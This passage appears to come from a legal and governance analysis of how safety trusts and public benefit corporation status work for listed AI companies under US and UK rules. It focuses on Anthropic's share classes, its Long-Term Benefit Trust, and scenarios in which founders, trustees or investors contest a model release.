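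The terms of the original charter matter a lot because a company may not be able to recreate a trust's right to choose directors if that right expires after listing. Before its offering, a company can provide that the trust's seats will increase from two to four over several years, and public shareholders then buy on those terms. A listed company without a trust could still nominate people whom a safety body recommends, since doing so gives nobody new votes. But shareholders could reject those candidates, and a later board could ignore the recommendations.

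### Whether a purpose trust can hold votes in London

The FCA allows weighted votes only for people and bodies with a specified link to the company when it first applies to list. Purpose trusts, which pursue an aim instead of benefiting named people, are not a named category. Such a trust could still qualify as a shareholder if it held its special share before the application. It would not qualify as another holder's vehicle, because a vehicle must be "established for the sole benefit of" an eligible person or wholly owned by one.

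A safety trust would qualify to hold the shares under a category meant for investors. *The new UK listing regime* (2024), a summary of the final rules, says an earlier version limited the shares to directors, employees and individual shareholders. The FCA then admitted institutional investors, a change the press called "a win for venture capital firms and sovereign wealth funds". Shoosmiths' *The FCA overhauls Listing Rules to revitalise UK capital markets*, a law firm's note, describes the new holders as pre-IPO investors that are "legal persons".

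A trust is not a legal person in English law, so its trustees own the shares. This makes the ten-year limit on such investors' extra votes harder to apply. The limit applies if the trustee is a company, but on a literal reading it does not apply if the trustees are individuals, because they are natural persons. A trust with individual trustees could still lose votes when one of them retires, because a holder may transfer weighted votes only to a vehicle that exists solely for that holder or belongs entirely to them, and a successor trustee is neither. The FCA might well look past the names on the share register and treat both arrangements alike. Neither arrangement clearly gives a private trust permanent weighted votes.

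English courts generally do not uphold private trusts for a purpose unless the purpose is charitable, so founders would probably need to use a charity, a company without shareholders or a trust under another country's law.

### Special shares and removal under British law

A special share might avoid these conditions if it carries no weighted votes. The London Stock Exchange has long listed companies with such shares. The British government holds one in BAE Systems and one in Rolls-Royce, and Reuters went public with a founders share that an independent body held to protect its journalism.

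A private special share became less secure in April 2026, when the FCA extended its conditions to all weighted voting rights shares. The amending instrument does not define that term, so a company could argue that a share with a right to appoint directors, and no vote at shareholder meetings, has no voting rights to weight. If the FCA agreed, the conditions on holders and transfers would not apply to the share. The rule that every share in a class must have equal votes would not apply either, because it covers only listed classes. If the FCA disagreed, the company could issue the share only to an eligible holder, and the ten-year question would arise again.

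British company law weakens the no-vote design because section 168 of the Companies Act 2006 lets shareholders remove any director by a simple majority of the votes cast. A company's articles cannot take that power away. A trust could appoint a replacement, but shareholders could remove that director too.

The usual defence against removal comes from *Bushell v Faith* (1970), in which the House of Lords upheld a clause giving a director's shares three votes each on any resolution to remove that director. Three siblings each owned 100 shares in a family company, and two sisters voted to remove their brother but lost by 200 votes to his 300. A similar clause could give a trust's share enough votes to defeat any removal. But the share would then carry extra votes at a shareholder meeting, making it much harder to argue that it is not a weighted voting share. A trust in a British company therefore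 has to choose between weak protection from removal and the FCA's limits on who holds votes and for how long. A Delaware company listed in London avoids the removal problem, since section 168 applies only to British companies.

### Controlling shareholders and outside influence

In London, a controlling shareholder is one who controls at least 30% of the votes on all or nearly all matters, alone or with others acting in concert. An investor with 30% of the ordinary shares meets that definition even if other shareholders regularly outvote it. A trust that appoints most of the board but votes on nothing else probably does not meet it, so the protections against controlling shareholders would apply to founders with large holdings but probably not to the trust.

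Under the FCA's *UKLR 5.3 Controlling shareholders* (2024), a company with a controlling shareholder must show that it can run its main business independently. Warning signs include pledging the business as security for the shareholder's funding, or having no access to finance from anyone else. A trust without money would raise neither concern. Since the 2024 reform, the company no longer needs a formal agreement with its controller, according to Reed Smith, and *The new UK listing regime* notes that the FCA deleted its guidance about improper influence outside normal governance.

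When founders do qualify as controllers, shareholders without ties to them get a separate vote on independent directors, which could conflict with a trust's right to appoint directors. The FCA's *UKLR 6.2 Requirements with continuing application* (2024) applies the vote to the election of an independent director "by shareholders", and it is unclear whether that includes an appointment by a trust alone. A company could avoid the question by not calling the trust's choices independent, though this would make it harder to comply with the Corporate Governance Code. The FCA also requires the board to publish a director's opinion if the director thinks a controller's resolution is meant to get round the listing rules. This requirement would not help if the founders proposed to abolish the trust, since abolishing a safety trust breaks no listing rule.

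Another provision in the same chapter could affect a trust's powers other than choosing directors. A listed company's board must keep its discretion over strategic decisions, which may not be limited by or transferred to anyone outside the company's group. It must also be able to act on key strategic matters without an outsider's recommendation. *Summary New Listing Rules*, a summary of the 2024 reform, explains that this kind of rule keeps externally managed companies out of the main category. Choosing directors leaves the board's discretion intact, but a trust's veto over the release of AI models would be a harder case, because a release can be a major strategic decision. The FCA might read the rule narrowly, since its target is companies that outsource their management, but the wording is broader.

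### "Comply or explain"

The Corporate Governance Code applies to every company in London's main category, according to *Changes to the UK Listing Rules*, a legal briefing on the 2024 reform. The Code expects half the board to be independent, which a company with a trust could find hard to achieve. It lists representing a significant shareholder among the circumstances that may compromise a director's independence, whereas the NYSE does not treat this as a problem in itself. A director appointed by a trust could easily count as such a representative, although the Code does not define "significant" and a trust with a single share fits the term awkwardly. The Code also expects shareholders to re-elect all directors every year and a mostly independent committee to lead appointments.

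The company could depart from each of these provisions if it explained why, and investors who disliked the explanation could vote against other directors or sell their shares. London's rules are stricter than New York's about who may hold votes but more flexible about who sits on the board.

An American AI company might never have to follow most of these rules. The FCA has a separate category for overseas companies whose main listing is elsewhere, and under its 2026 instrument the main category's admission rules do not apply to them. A company with a trust could list first on Nasdaq and add a London listing later.

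### No test of safety knowledge

Every member of an NYSE company's audit committee must be financially literate or become so within a reasonable time, and at least one must have accounting or related financial experience. Neither American exchange requires any director to understand AI or its risks, nor does the British Code. A company must have a confidential channel for employees to report questionable accounting, but the listing rules do not require one for employees to report a model they think is dangerous.

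Independence tests can even exclude the people who know most about safety. A company's former head of safety cannot count as independent for three years after leaving. If an AI company pays $600,000 a year to a model-testing firm with $10 million in annual revenue, the firm's chief executive can still qualify under the NYSE's rules, where the threshold is $1 million. The same person would not qualify under Nasdaq's rules, where the threshold is the greater of $200,000 and 5% of the recipient's revenue, here $500,000. A retired banker with no AI experience would pass both tests. The exclusions are reasonable because someone who depends on the company's money may hesitate to challenge it, but they leave a trust with fewer expert candidates.

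The committees' duties are mostly financial too. The NYSE's commentary suggests that a pay committee consider the company's performance, its shareholder return relative to other companies, pay at comparable companies and past awards when it sets a chief executive's long-term incentives. The committee may add safety targets but does not have to. An audit committee must help the board oversee legal compliance, which would include any safety duties imposed by statute. The British Code now expects boards to declare whether their material controls, including operational ones, worked. An AI developer's board decides which controls are material and could reasonably include safety controls.

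The comparison below assumes a Delaware company in New York and a British company in London's main category.

| What a trust might want to do | NYSE | Nasdaq | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elect most directors under a right that predates listing | Yes | Yes | Probably, but the treatment of a special share is unclear |
| Bypass the nominating committee | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company explains |
| Have its choices count as independent | Yes, if they have no material ties to the company | Yes, on a similar test | Doubtful if the trust is a "significant shareholder" |
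| Put its own trustees on the audit committee | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, if the company explains any departure from the Code |
| Stop other shareholders removing its directors | Yes, except for cause | Yes, except for cause | Only with extra votes, which may expire after ten years |
| Gain a board majority after listing | Probably not | Probably not | No, if its share counts as weighted and it was not eligible at first listing |
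| Veto a model release | No listing rule against it | No listing rule against it | May conflict with the rule on board discretion |
| Rely on the rules to require safety expertise | No | No | No |

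## Public benefit corporation status after listing

Stock exchanges have rules about who sits on a listed company's board, but the directors' duties come from company law. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors must consider more than shareholders' financial interests. According to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a legal practice note by Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, Delaware created the form in August 2013. A PBC keeps its status when it lists, but its shareholders change, and only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to consider those other interests.

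### What directors of an ordinary company owe

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company already have a lot of freedom to spend money on safety. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to decisions by informed directors who act in good faith and have no personal stake in the outcome. A board can justify delaying a product for six months of testing by arguing that an accident would cost shareholders more than the delay. But directors run into legal trouble when they admit that they are not trying to make shareholders better off.

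The Delaware Court of Chancery dealt with such directors in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, the controlling shareholders of the classified-advertising website craigslist, wanted to keep most of its listings free. eBay owned 28.4% of the company and had launched a competing site. The two men adopted a poison pill, which would have heavily diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares, or the stake of anyone who bought a large block from it. They argued that the pill would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. The court struck it down, holding that directors of a for-profit company must "promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders". Craigslist could keep giving listings away, but its directors could not use their powers against another shareholder to defend a policy of not maximising the company's value.

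A takeover bid puts similar pressure on a board. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by the Associated Press, argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Delaware law gives boards somewhat more room. In *Air Products v. Airgas* (2011), the same court let a board keep a poison pill against a cash offer well above the earlier market price, accepting as a reason the directors' belief that the company was worth more than the bid. Distrust of the buyer's plans for the public would have been much harder to defend.

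### What the Delaware statute requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, sections 361 to 368 of the General Corporation Law, requires a public benefit corporation to name one or more specific public benefits in its charter. A public benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than shareholders as such, and no official checks whether it is worthwhile. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes an earlier version, from 2021, that ended with "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

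Section 365 requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. It does not specify how much weight each should get, so a board can meet the requirement whether it gives up a tenth of the company's profits for safety or a thousandth.

The same section protects directors from lawsuits over how they balance competing interests. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself make a director interested. This rule matters at AI companies because a director may hold very valuable stock, and the decision to release a model may move its price.

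A director who fails to balance will rarely owe damages. Delaware lets a charter exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance counts as neither for this purpose if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Founders who wanted directors to face damages for breaching the duty could write the opposite rule into the charter, though they might then struggle to recruit directors.

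At least every two years, the company must send shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have it audited by an outsider, but its charter or bylaws can require publication, more frequent statements or third-party certification.

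Anthropic has said that it will report on its public benefit every year, which is more often than the law requires. The *Public Benefit Report* page lists five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". The foreword to the 2026 report cites help with an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found with Claude. Both examples involve people using the company's product, so the public benefit came from its business. A shareholder trying to judge how the company balances profit against public benefit would learn more from a list of profitable things it decided not to do.

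### Who can sue, and with how many shares

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A person harmed by an AI system may have an ordinary claim for the injury, but cannot sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. The subchapter also gives no enforcement role to a regulator or the state's attorney general.

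Most shareholders cannot sue on their own over the balancing duty. In an ordinary Delaware company, a holder of even one share can bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook, a collection of online law textbooks. For suits over the balancing duty, Section 367 requires the plaintiffs, alone or together, to own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national securities exchange, the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. The $2 million minimum therefore applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

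At the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) charged in its offering, a suit requires

$2,000,000 / $83 ≈ 24,096.4

which rounds up to 24,097 shares, or about 24,100. A group of 241 people with 100 shares each would have enough. The number falls as the price rises. Rao (2026), in *Form 4*, the notice that company insiders file when they trade, reported selling shares for about $90 and $92 on 27 November. At those prices, plaintiffs would need roughly 22,000.

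Listing made a lawsuit far easier to bring. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), so 2% would be about $30 billion. That valuation includes shares employees could still acquire through options, so 2% of the outstanding shares would be worth somewhat less. In May, when Anthropic was private and investors valued it at $965 billion, a suit would have required $19.3 billion of stock. Only its largest backers could have come close to that, but a wealthy individual or a small pension fund can now qualify.

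The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors probably cannot sue under Section 367. It holds one share, far less than 2% of the total, and that share has no obvious market value because it carries no economic rights and the trustees cannot sell it. The trust would have to act by changing directors instead. Seven of Anthropic's business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering. The threshold in Section 367 is based on shares, not votes, so a holder with enough of this stock should be able to sue. But several of these companies sell chips or computing power to AI developers, so they would have little reason to complain that Anthropic was growing too fast.

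Plaintiffs also face the usual obstacles to a derivative suit. They must have owned shares when the board made the disputed decision, so an activist who buys stock after a reckless model release cannot sue over that release. Before suing, they must either ask the board to act or show that enough of the directors could not judge the request impartially, which is hard to show when most directors are outsiders.

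Investors who think the company is spending too much on safety can use the same provision, because shareholders' financial interests are among those the board must balance. These investors are probably better funded than people who want more caution.

### How little a court would review

Suppose a board approves a new model although its safety team wanted three more months of testing. The directors, none of whom had a conflict of interest, read the team's report, questioned the team's leader and concluded that a competitor's less careful model would otherwise take the market. A shareholder who sued would almost certainly lose, because a reasonable person could have made the same choice. The same would be true of a shareholder who sued over lost money if the board had waited the three months and lost $5 billion in sales.

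The requirement that directors be informed constrains them a little. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without seeing any valuation study, had not informed themselves. A board that approved a dangerous model without asking for the test results might fail to meet the requirement in the same way. Even then, the realistic remedy would be an order to halt or reconsider the decision, not damages, and users might have had the model for months by the time a court acted.

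The $2 million minimum does not apply to shareholders who sue under securities law over misleading statements about safety.

### How a company leaves the status

Until 2020, giving up public benefit corporation (PBC) status was harder than making most other charter changes. Section 363 of the Delaware Code required a two-thirds vote of the outstanding stock to become a PBC or to stop being one (*Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights*, 2019). On 23 June 2020, Delaware's legislature passed a bill removing this requirement (Zeberkiewicz, *2020 Amendments to the General Corporation Law of the State of Delaware*, 2020). Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers* (2020) explains that the threshold fell to a majority of the outstanding shares in both directions, for mergers as well as charter amendments. The change made PBC status more attractive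 to adopt. Veeva, a software company that had listed in 2013 as an ordinary corporation, became a PBC in 2021.

A public benefit corporation can now drop that status if its board proposes an amendment and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the general vote, so under the default rule they could approve such an amendment without other shareholders. The board would still have to propose it, and the trust elects most of the board.

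A company's charter can make it harder to give up public benefit status, because the majority vote is only a default, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' briefings. The simplest way is to require a larger vote. If leaving took two-thirds of all votes, founders with 50.1% would need another 16.6 points, or about a third of everyone else's votes. Delaware law also prevents a company from deleting such a clause by a smaller vote than the clause requires.

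A separate vote for the mission guardian's class of shares would be stronger, because other shareholders could not outvote it. The charter has to create this vote expressly, because removing PBC status would not change a trust's right to elect directors and so would not trigger Delaware's automatic class vote. The clause should also cover mergers and sales of the business, or a later board could end PBC status by selling the company to an ordinary corporation. It also needs to cover changes to the stated benefit, which a company could otherwise rewrite until it meant very little.

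Founders who want such protections should adopt them before listing, because afterwards the company has to persuade public shareholders to limit their own ability to reverse the decision later.

### New York and London

Neither the NYSE nor Nasdaq has special listing rules for PBCs. The exchanges do not require the statement that PBCs issue every two years or a board committee on the public benefit, and a company would not lose its listing for giving up PBC status. Share buyers may hardly notice that a company is a PBC. A PBC without "PBC" in its name must normally notify people to whom it issues shares, but offerings registered with the SEC are exempt. Notices of shareholder meetings must always state that the company is a PBC.

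Britain has no equivalent of the PBC. The nearest form is the community interest company, but its dividend cap and asset lock make it unsuitable for raising billions from investors. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors of most British companies to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. They must have regard to matters such as the long term, employees and the community, but as part of pursuing shareholders' benefit, whereas a PBC's stated benefit is an aim in its own right.

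A British company can get much closer to PBC status by amending its articles. Under section 172(2), if a company has purposes other than its members' benefit, its directors' duty extends to achieving them. British companies that want B Corp certification from the non-profit B Lab already add a purpose of having a positive impact on society and the environment. An AI developer could add the safe development of AI as a purpose instead.

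Removing the purpose in Britain would take 75% of the votes cast, compared with a majority of all voting shares in Delaware. The British rule is stricter only when turnout is above two-thirds, because 75% of two-thirds is half of all votes. The articles can also entrench the clause by setting stricter conditions for changing it.

A shareholder in a British company needs no minimum stake to bring a derivative claim but does need the court's permission. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity with 27 shares in Shell, asked for permission in 2023 to sue the company's directors over their climate strategy. The High Court refused, largely because British courts, like Delaware's, leave directors to decide how to weigh competing considerations.

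| | Ordinary Delaware company | Delaware PBC | British company with a purpose in its articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' aim | Value for shareholders | A balance of shareholders' money, affected people and the stated benefit | Shareholders' benefit and the stated purpose |
| Stake needed to sue over that aim | One share | 2%, or $2 million of shares if less and the company is listed on a US exchange | One share, with the court's permission |
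| Report on the wider aim | None required | Every two years, to shareholders | Yearly statement on section 172, if the company is large |
| Vote to drop the wider aim | Not applicable | Majority of all voting shares, unless the charter requires more | 75% of votes cast, unless the articles require more |

A Delaware PBC could list in London and keep its status, because Delaware law would still govern its directors' duties. But listing only in London would make their PBC duties much harder to enforce. Shareholders can sue with $2 million of stock only if the company is listed on a "national securities exchange", which in US law normally means one registered with the SEC. The London Stock Exchange is not registered, so shareholders of a company as large as Anthropic would need about $30 billion of stock to sue. Listing in New York as well would avoid the problem.

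### Does the status bind directors to safety?

People who think public benefit corporation (PBC) status binds directors can point to the statute, which says a board "shall" balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests. Anthropic likewise says its status "requires" this balance, and Axios called that status a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation. Investors would also have no reason to discount a company's shares for being a PBC if the status changed nothing. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose board might have had to consider how the company's sale would affect public debate if it had been a PBC.

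Experts in the same Associated Press story thought the law gives Anthropic wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell worried that people immersed in Silicon Valley and convinced their work is good for humanity may not ask the right questions about it. Anthropic's stated benefit allows this problem because it covers developing AI as well as doing so responsibly. One director could argue in good faith that releasing a model early keeps a careful company ahead of careless ones, and another could cite the same benefit to argue for delay. A charter with a narrower benefit, such as reducing the risk of catastrophic AI accidents, would leave less room for the first argument.

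Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) that self-appointed people at OpenAI and Anthropic decide how much profit to sacrifice, which creates a possibly unmanageable conflict with investors. Fortune (2026) reports Fried's view that OpenAI's conversion to a PBC in October 2025 did not solve the underlying problem. The statute gives this view some support, since it lets whoever controls the board decide how much profit to sacrifice.

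In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, doubts that companies will restrain themselves under investor pressure. He cites tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol, and compares competing companies to footballers who start fouling when nobody referees the match. He wants the law to constrain them, including, at least at first, through strict liability for companies whose use of AI harms people. He also recommends that boards set up a committee for the main risks of their industry, because audit committees are already busy with the accounts. A PBC could write such a committee into its charter, but the statute does not require one.

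The "only permits" side has the stronger legal argument. Directors must consider the public benefit, and ignoring it completely would be a breach, but the law does not require them to make any particular sacrifice for it. The permission is still valuable. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would, if shareholders approved, commit 5% of its shares to a fund for purposes such as large donations and help for workers who lose out to AI. Those shares are worth about $75 billion at the offer price. An ordinary company that gave away so much would risk a lawsuit like eBay's, but a PBC's board can defend the gift as part of balancing shareholders' interests against the public benefit, though a later board could also defend giving nothing more.

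## How Anthropic's structure works on Nasdaq

Public benefit corporation status lets a board give up profit for safety, so a lot depends on who chooses the board and who can replace it. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors, and the seven co-founders control nearly every other shareholder vote. The people who bought shares in November have a claim on the company's profits but almost no say in how it is run.

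### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic closed its offering on 20 November. The underwriters used an option to buy 147 million shares on top of the 980 million first announced, bringing the total to 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of that, and existing shareholders who sold some of their stock received the rest. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, buyers in the offering got about 6% of the company.

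On the same day, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC bought their $26 billion of non-voting shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees. Anthropic's stock closed at $88.91 on its second day of trading.

Some of these partners have influence that does not come from votes. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more in financing, subject to conditions, but its purchase of about $10 billion of shares cut that to $10 billion. A partner that disliked an expensive safety decision could not vote against it but could offer worse terms in the next contract.

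### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only Class A trades on Nasdaq. The table draws on the cover of Anthropic's October prospectus and Lichtenberg's reading of the filing.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights | When it ends or converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | General matters, one vote per share; 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Yes | Does not convert |
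| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None | No end date on the prospectus cover |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, including the directors the trust does not elect; always 50.1% | None | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it |
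| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | None | No expiry date |

The board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors, and the general vote, which the founders control, decides the other three. Before the listing, outside investors had a seat. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out from the charter in force in early October that holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, while holders of preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. Class F now votes on all three seats that do not belong to the trust, so the listing gave the founders control of the investors' seat without changing the trust's four.

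### A vote that issuing shares cannot dilute

Class F has no fixed number of votes. Its votes rise and fall with everyone else's so that it always has 50.1% of the total. If all other shares together have V votes on a general matter and Class F has F, then

F / (F + V) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 / 0.499) × V ≈ 1.004V

If the other shares have 4 billion votes, Class F has about 4.016 billion. If Anthropic then issues another 2 billion Class A shares, Class F rises to about 6.024 billion, and the founders still have 50.1% of the votes. The founders can sell their own Class A shares without affecting Class F.

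Ordinary ten-vote shares would have worked badly for these founders. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, so together they have roughly 9% of the company, about the stake at which ten-vote shares give a majority. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with less than 2% of the company and, with ten-vote shares, only about 16% of the vote. Class F lets them give away the equity and keep control. They can also vote their Class A shares, so if they held a tenth of that class, their total vote would be about 55%.

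The founders can use this power only if a majority of the continuing founders, or four when all seven remain, agrees on how Class F votes. Otherwise, Class F splits its votes in the same proportions as Class A, and the result is the same as if Class F did not exist.

Existing shareholders had to approve the new Class F before the offering. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported the request. Investors who already owned a large part of the company were therefore giving up influence that people who bought in November never had. Under Nasdaq's voting policy, Anthropic almost certainly could not have created Class F after listing.

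### An activist buys 40% of Class A

Suppose a hedge fund that wants faster releases and higher profits buys 40% of the Class A shares. The founders' shares and those in the offering already come to about 2.8 billion, so this would cost more than $90 billion at the offer price, and probably several times that once the remaining shares are counted.

The fund would have 40% of 49.9%, or about 20% of the general vote. Even if it bought every Class A share, it would have 49.9% and would lose to Class F. It could not elect any of the three directors chosen by general vote, or any of the trust's four. Anthropic tells Class A holders in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Buying Class N shares from the business partners would not help either. Those shares generally gain votes when an outsider buys them, but Class F's votes increase to match.

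The fund's best chance is a split among the founders. Class F would then follow Class A, and if only the Class A shares that actually vote are counted, the fund alone would have a majority whenever Class A turnout was below 80%. It could then win all three general seats, but the trust's directors would still outnumber the fund's by four to three.

### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic created Class T in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted to give directors the accountability and incentives to balance investors' interests against its public benefit, especially "at key junctures" where its decisions would affect people far beyond the company. When the shares began trading, Dario Amodei told the audience at Nasdaq that Anthropic had had "an obsession with safety and public benefit" from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put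 humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, elect their own successors, and may not have any financial interest in Anthropic. Four were serving in late October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

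None of the four trustees became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body, and its choice of directors supports this. In early October, the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps left in May. These directors know how to supervise a large company and challenge its chief executive, which may matter more on a board than technical knowledge. But they would depend on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers to tell them when a model was dangerous.

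Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the selection of five such people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped pick the first trustees, which Frazier thought could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Because trustees elect their own successors, they can prolong the effect of that first choice by picking like-minded people, and shareholders cannot vote them out in an ordinary election.

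Outsiders have few ways to hold the trustees to their purpose. The trust is a purpose trust, so it has no individual beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting their task. The trust agreement lets the company enforce it, as well as groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post from 2024, quotes this provision from *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the outside lawyers who designed the trust. The provision gives enforcement rights to people with a financial stake in Anthropic but not to the public the trust is meant to serve.

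Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only through the directors. The charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Advance notice gives the trustees time to speak to their directors, who can then act.

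### The trust's directors want to delay a model

Suppose the safety team finds a serious problem in a new model. The trust's four directors want to delay its release by six months, and the founders want to release it now. If the matter reaches the board and all four vote together, they win four to three. The board can instruct Amodei to wait and can dismiss him as chief executive if he refuses. He would keep his board seat, since directors cannot remove one another, and the founders could elect him again the next year.

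The founders could not remove the four directors without cause, because only the trust can do that. They would also have a weak legal case. Gadinis (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test*, cites *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a July decision in which the Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed that directors of public benefit corporations have a balancing duty.

The plan can fail in several ways. The directors may never hear about the model, because Frazier had found no explicit requirement for management to refer a release to the board, so someone in management or on the board has to raise the issue. The plan also needs all four seats filled. With one empty, as in early October, the vote would be three to three, and under the charter at that time Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie in favor of release unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees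 can prevent this by filling vacancies quickly, but Kreps' seat had been empty for about five months. Even with all four seats filled, there would be a majority for release if one of those directors changed sides.

Staff might matter more than any of these rules. OpenAI's employees forced their board to take Altman back even though they had no formal vote, and Anthropic's Class E shares give employees votes on some protections. Mowshowitz believes founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, its directors must consider whether staff would support a delay before they order one. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The trust's directors could most easily keep a delay in place if the safety team had put its concerns in writing and much of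 the staff shared them.

Four votes could also force a release if the founders wanted to wait but the trust's directors thought a competitor was about to take the market. The trust makes it harder for one group to control the company, but it promotes caution only as long as the trustees choose cautious directors.

### The founders want to end the trust

Before the listing, investors could in principle overrule the trust. "Failsafe" provisions in Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Critics asked how large that supermajority had to be. In the 2024 post *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a writer who had obtained the charter from Delaware reported the voting thresholds it contained and was mildly reassured to find nothing worse. The earlier post on whether the trust was powerless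 had criticized Anthropic for never showing publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

Shortly before the listing, Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported a Harvard Law paper's point that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust arrangement. But by October, loops found no provision in the amended charter that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several share classes agreed. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement.

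Suppose the seven founders, after a series of expensive delays, want to abolish Class T. The trust's four directors could refuse to propose an ordinary charter amendment, and even if one of them switched sides, the trust could reject it in the separate class vote. The founders' 50.1% would decide only the general vote.

The founders therefore need an override, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving them one if the employees join them. Neither group can do it alone. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on "specified protections", which very likely include the trust's powers. Public shareholders probably have no say in the override. If it needed a separate Class A vote, they could block it, which would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning that they generally cannot affect any outcome.

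If this reading is right, the listing moved the power to end the trust from large investors to Anthropic's employees. The trust is then safer from large investors than Gioino's headline suggests, but it depends more on the staff. Many employees joined because of the company's mission and could refuse to help the founders. But they also tend to own stock, and the founders would be most likely to ask for their votes after the trust's directors had made a decision that lowered the share price. Management also decides whom to hire, so the founders could gradually change who holds Class E. The size of the majority required among employees matters a great deal, because a bare majority could form in a bad quarter, while three-quarters would take a much broader loss of faith in the trust.

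The founders could also try to persuade the trustees. Trustees who no longer believed in the trust's purpose could choose directors the founders liked, with no need to amend anything.

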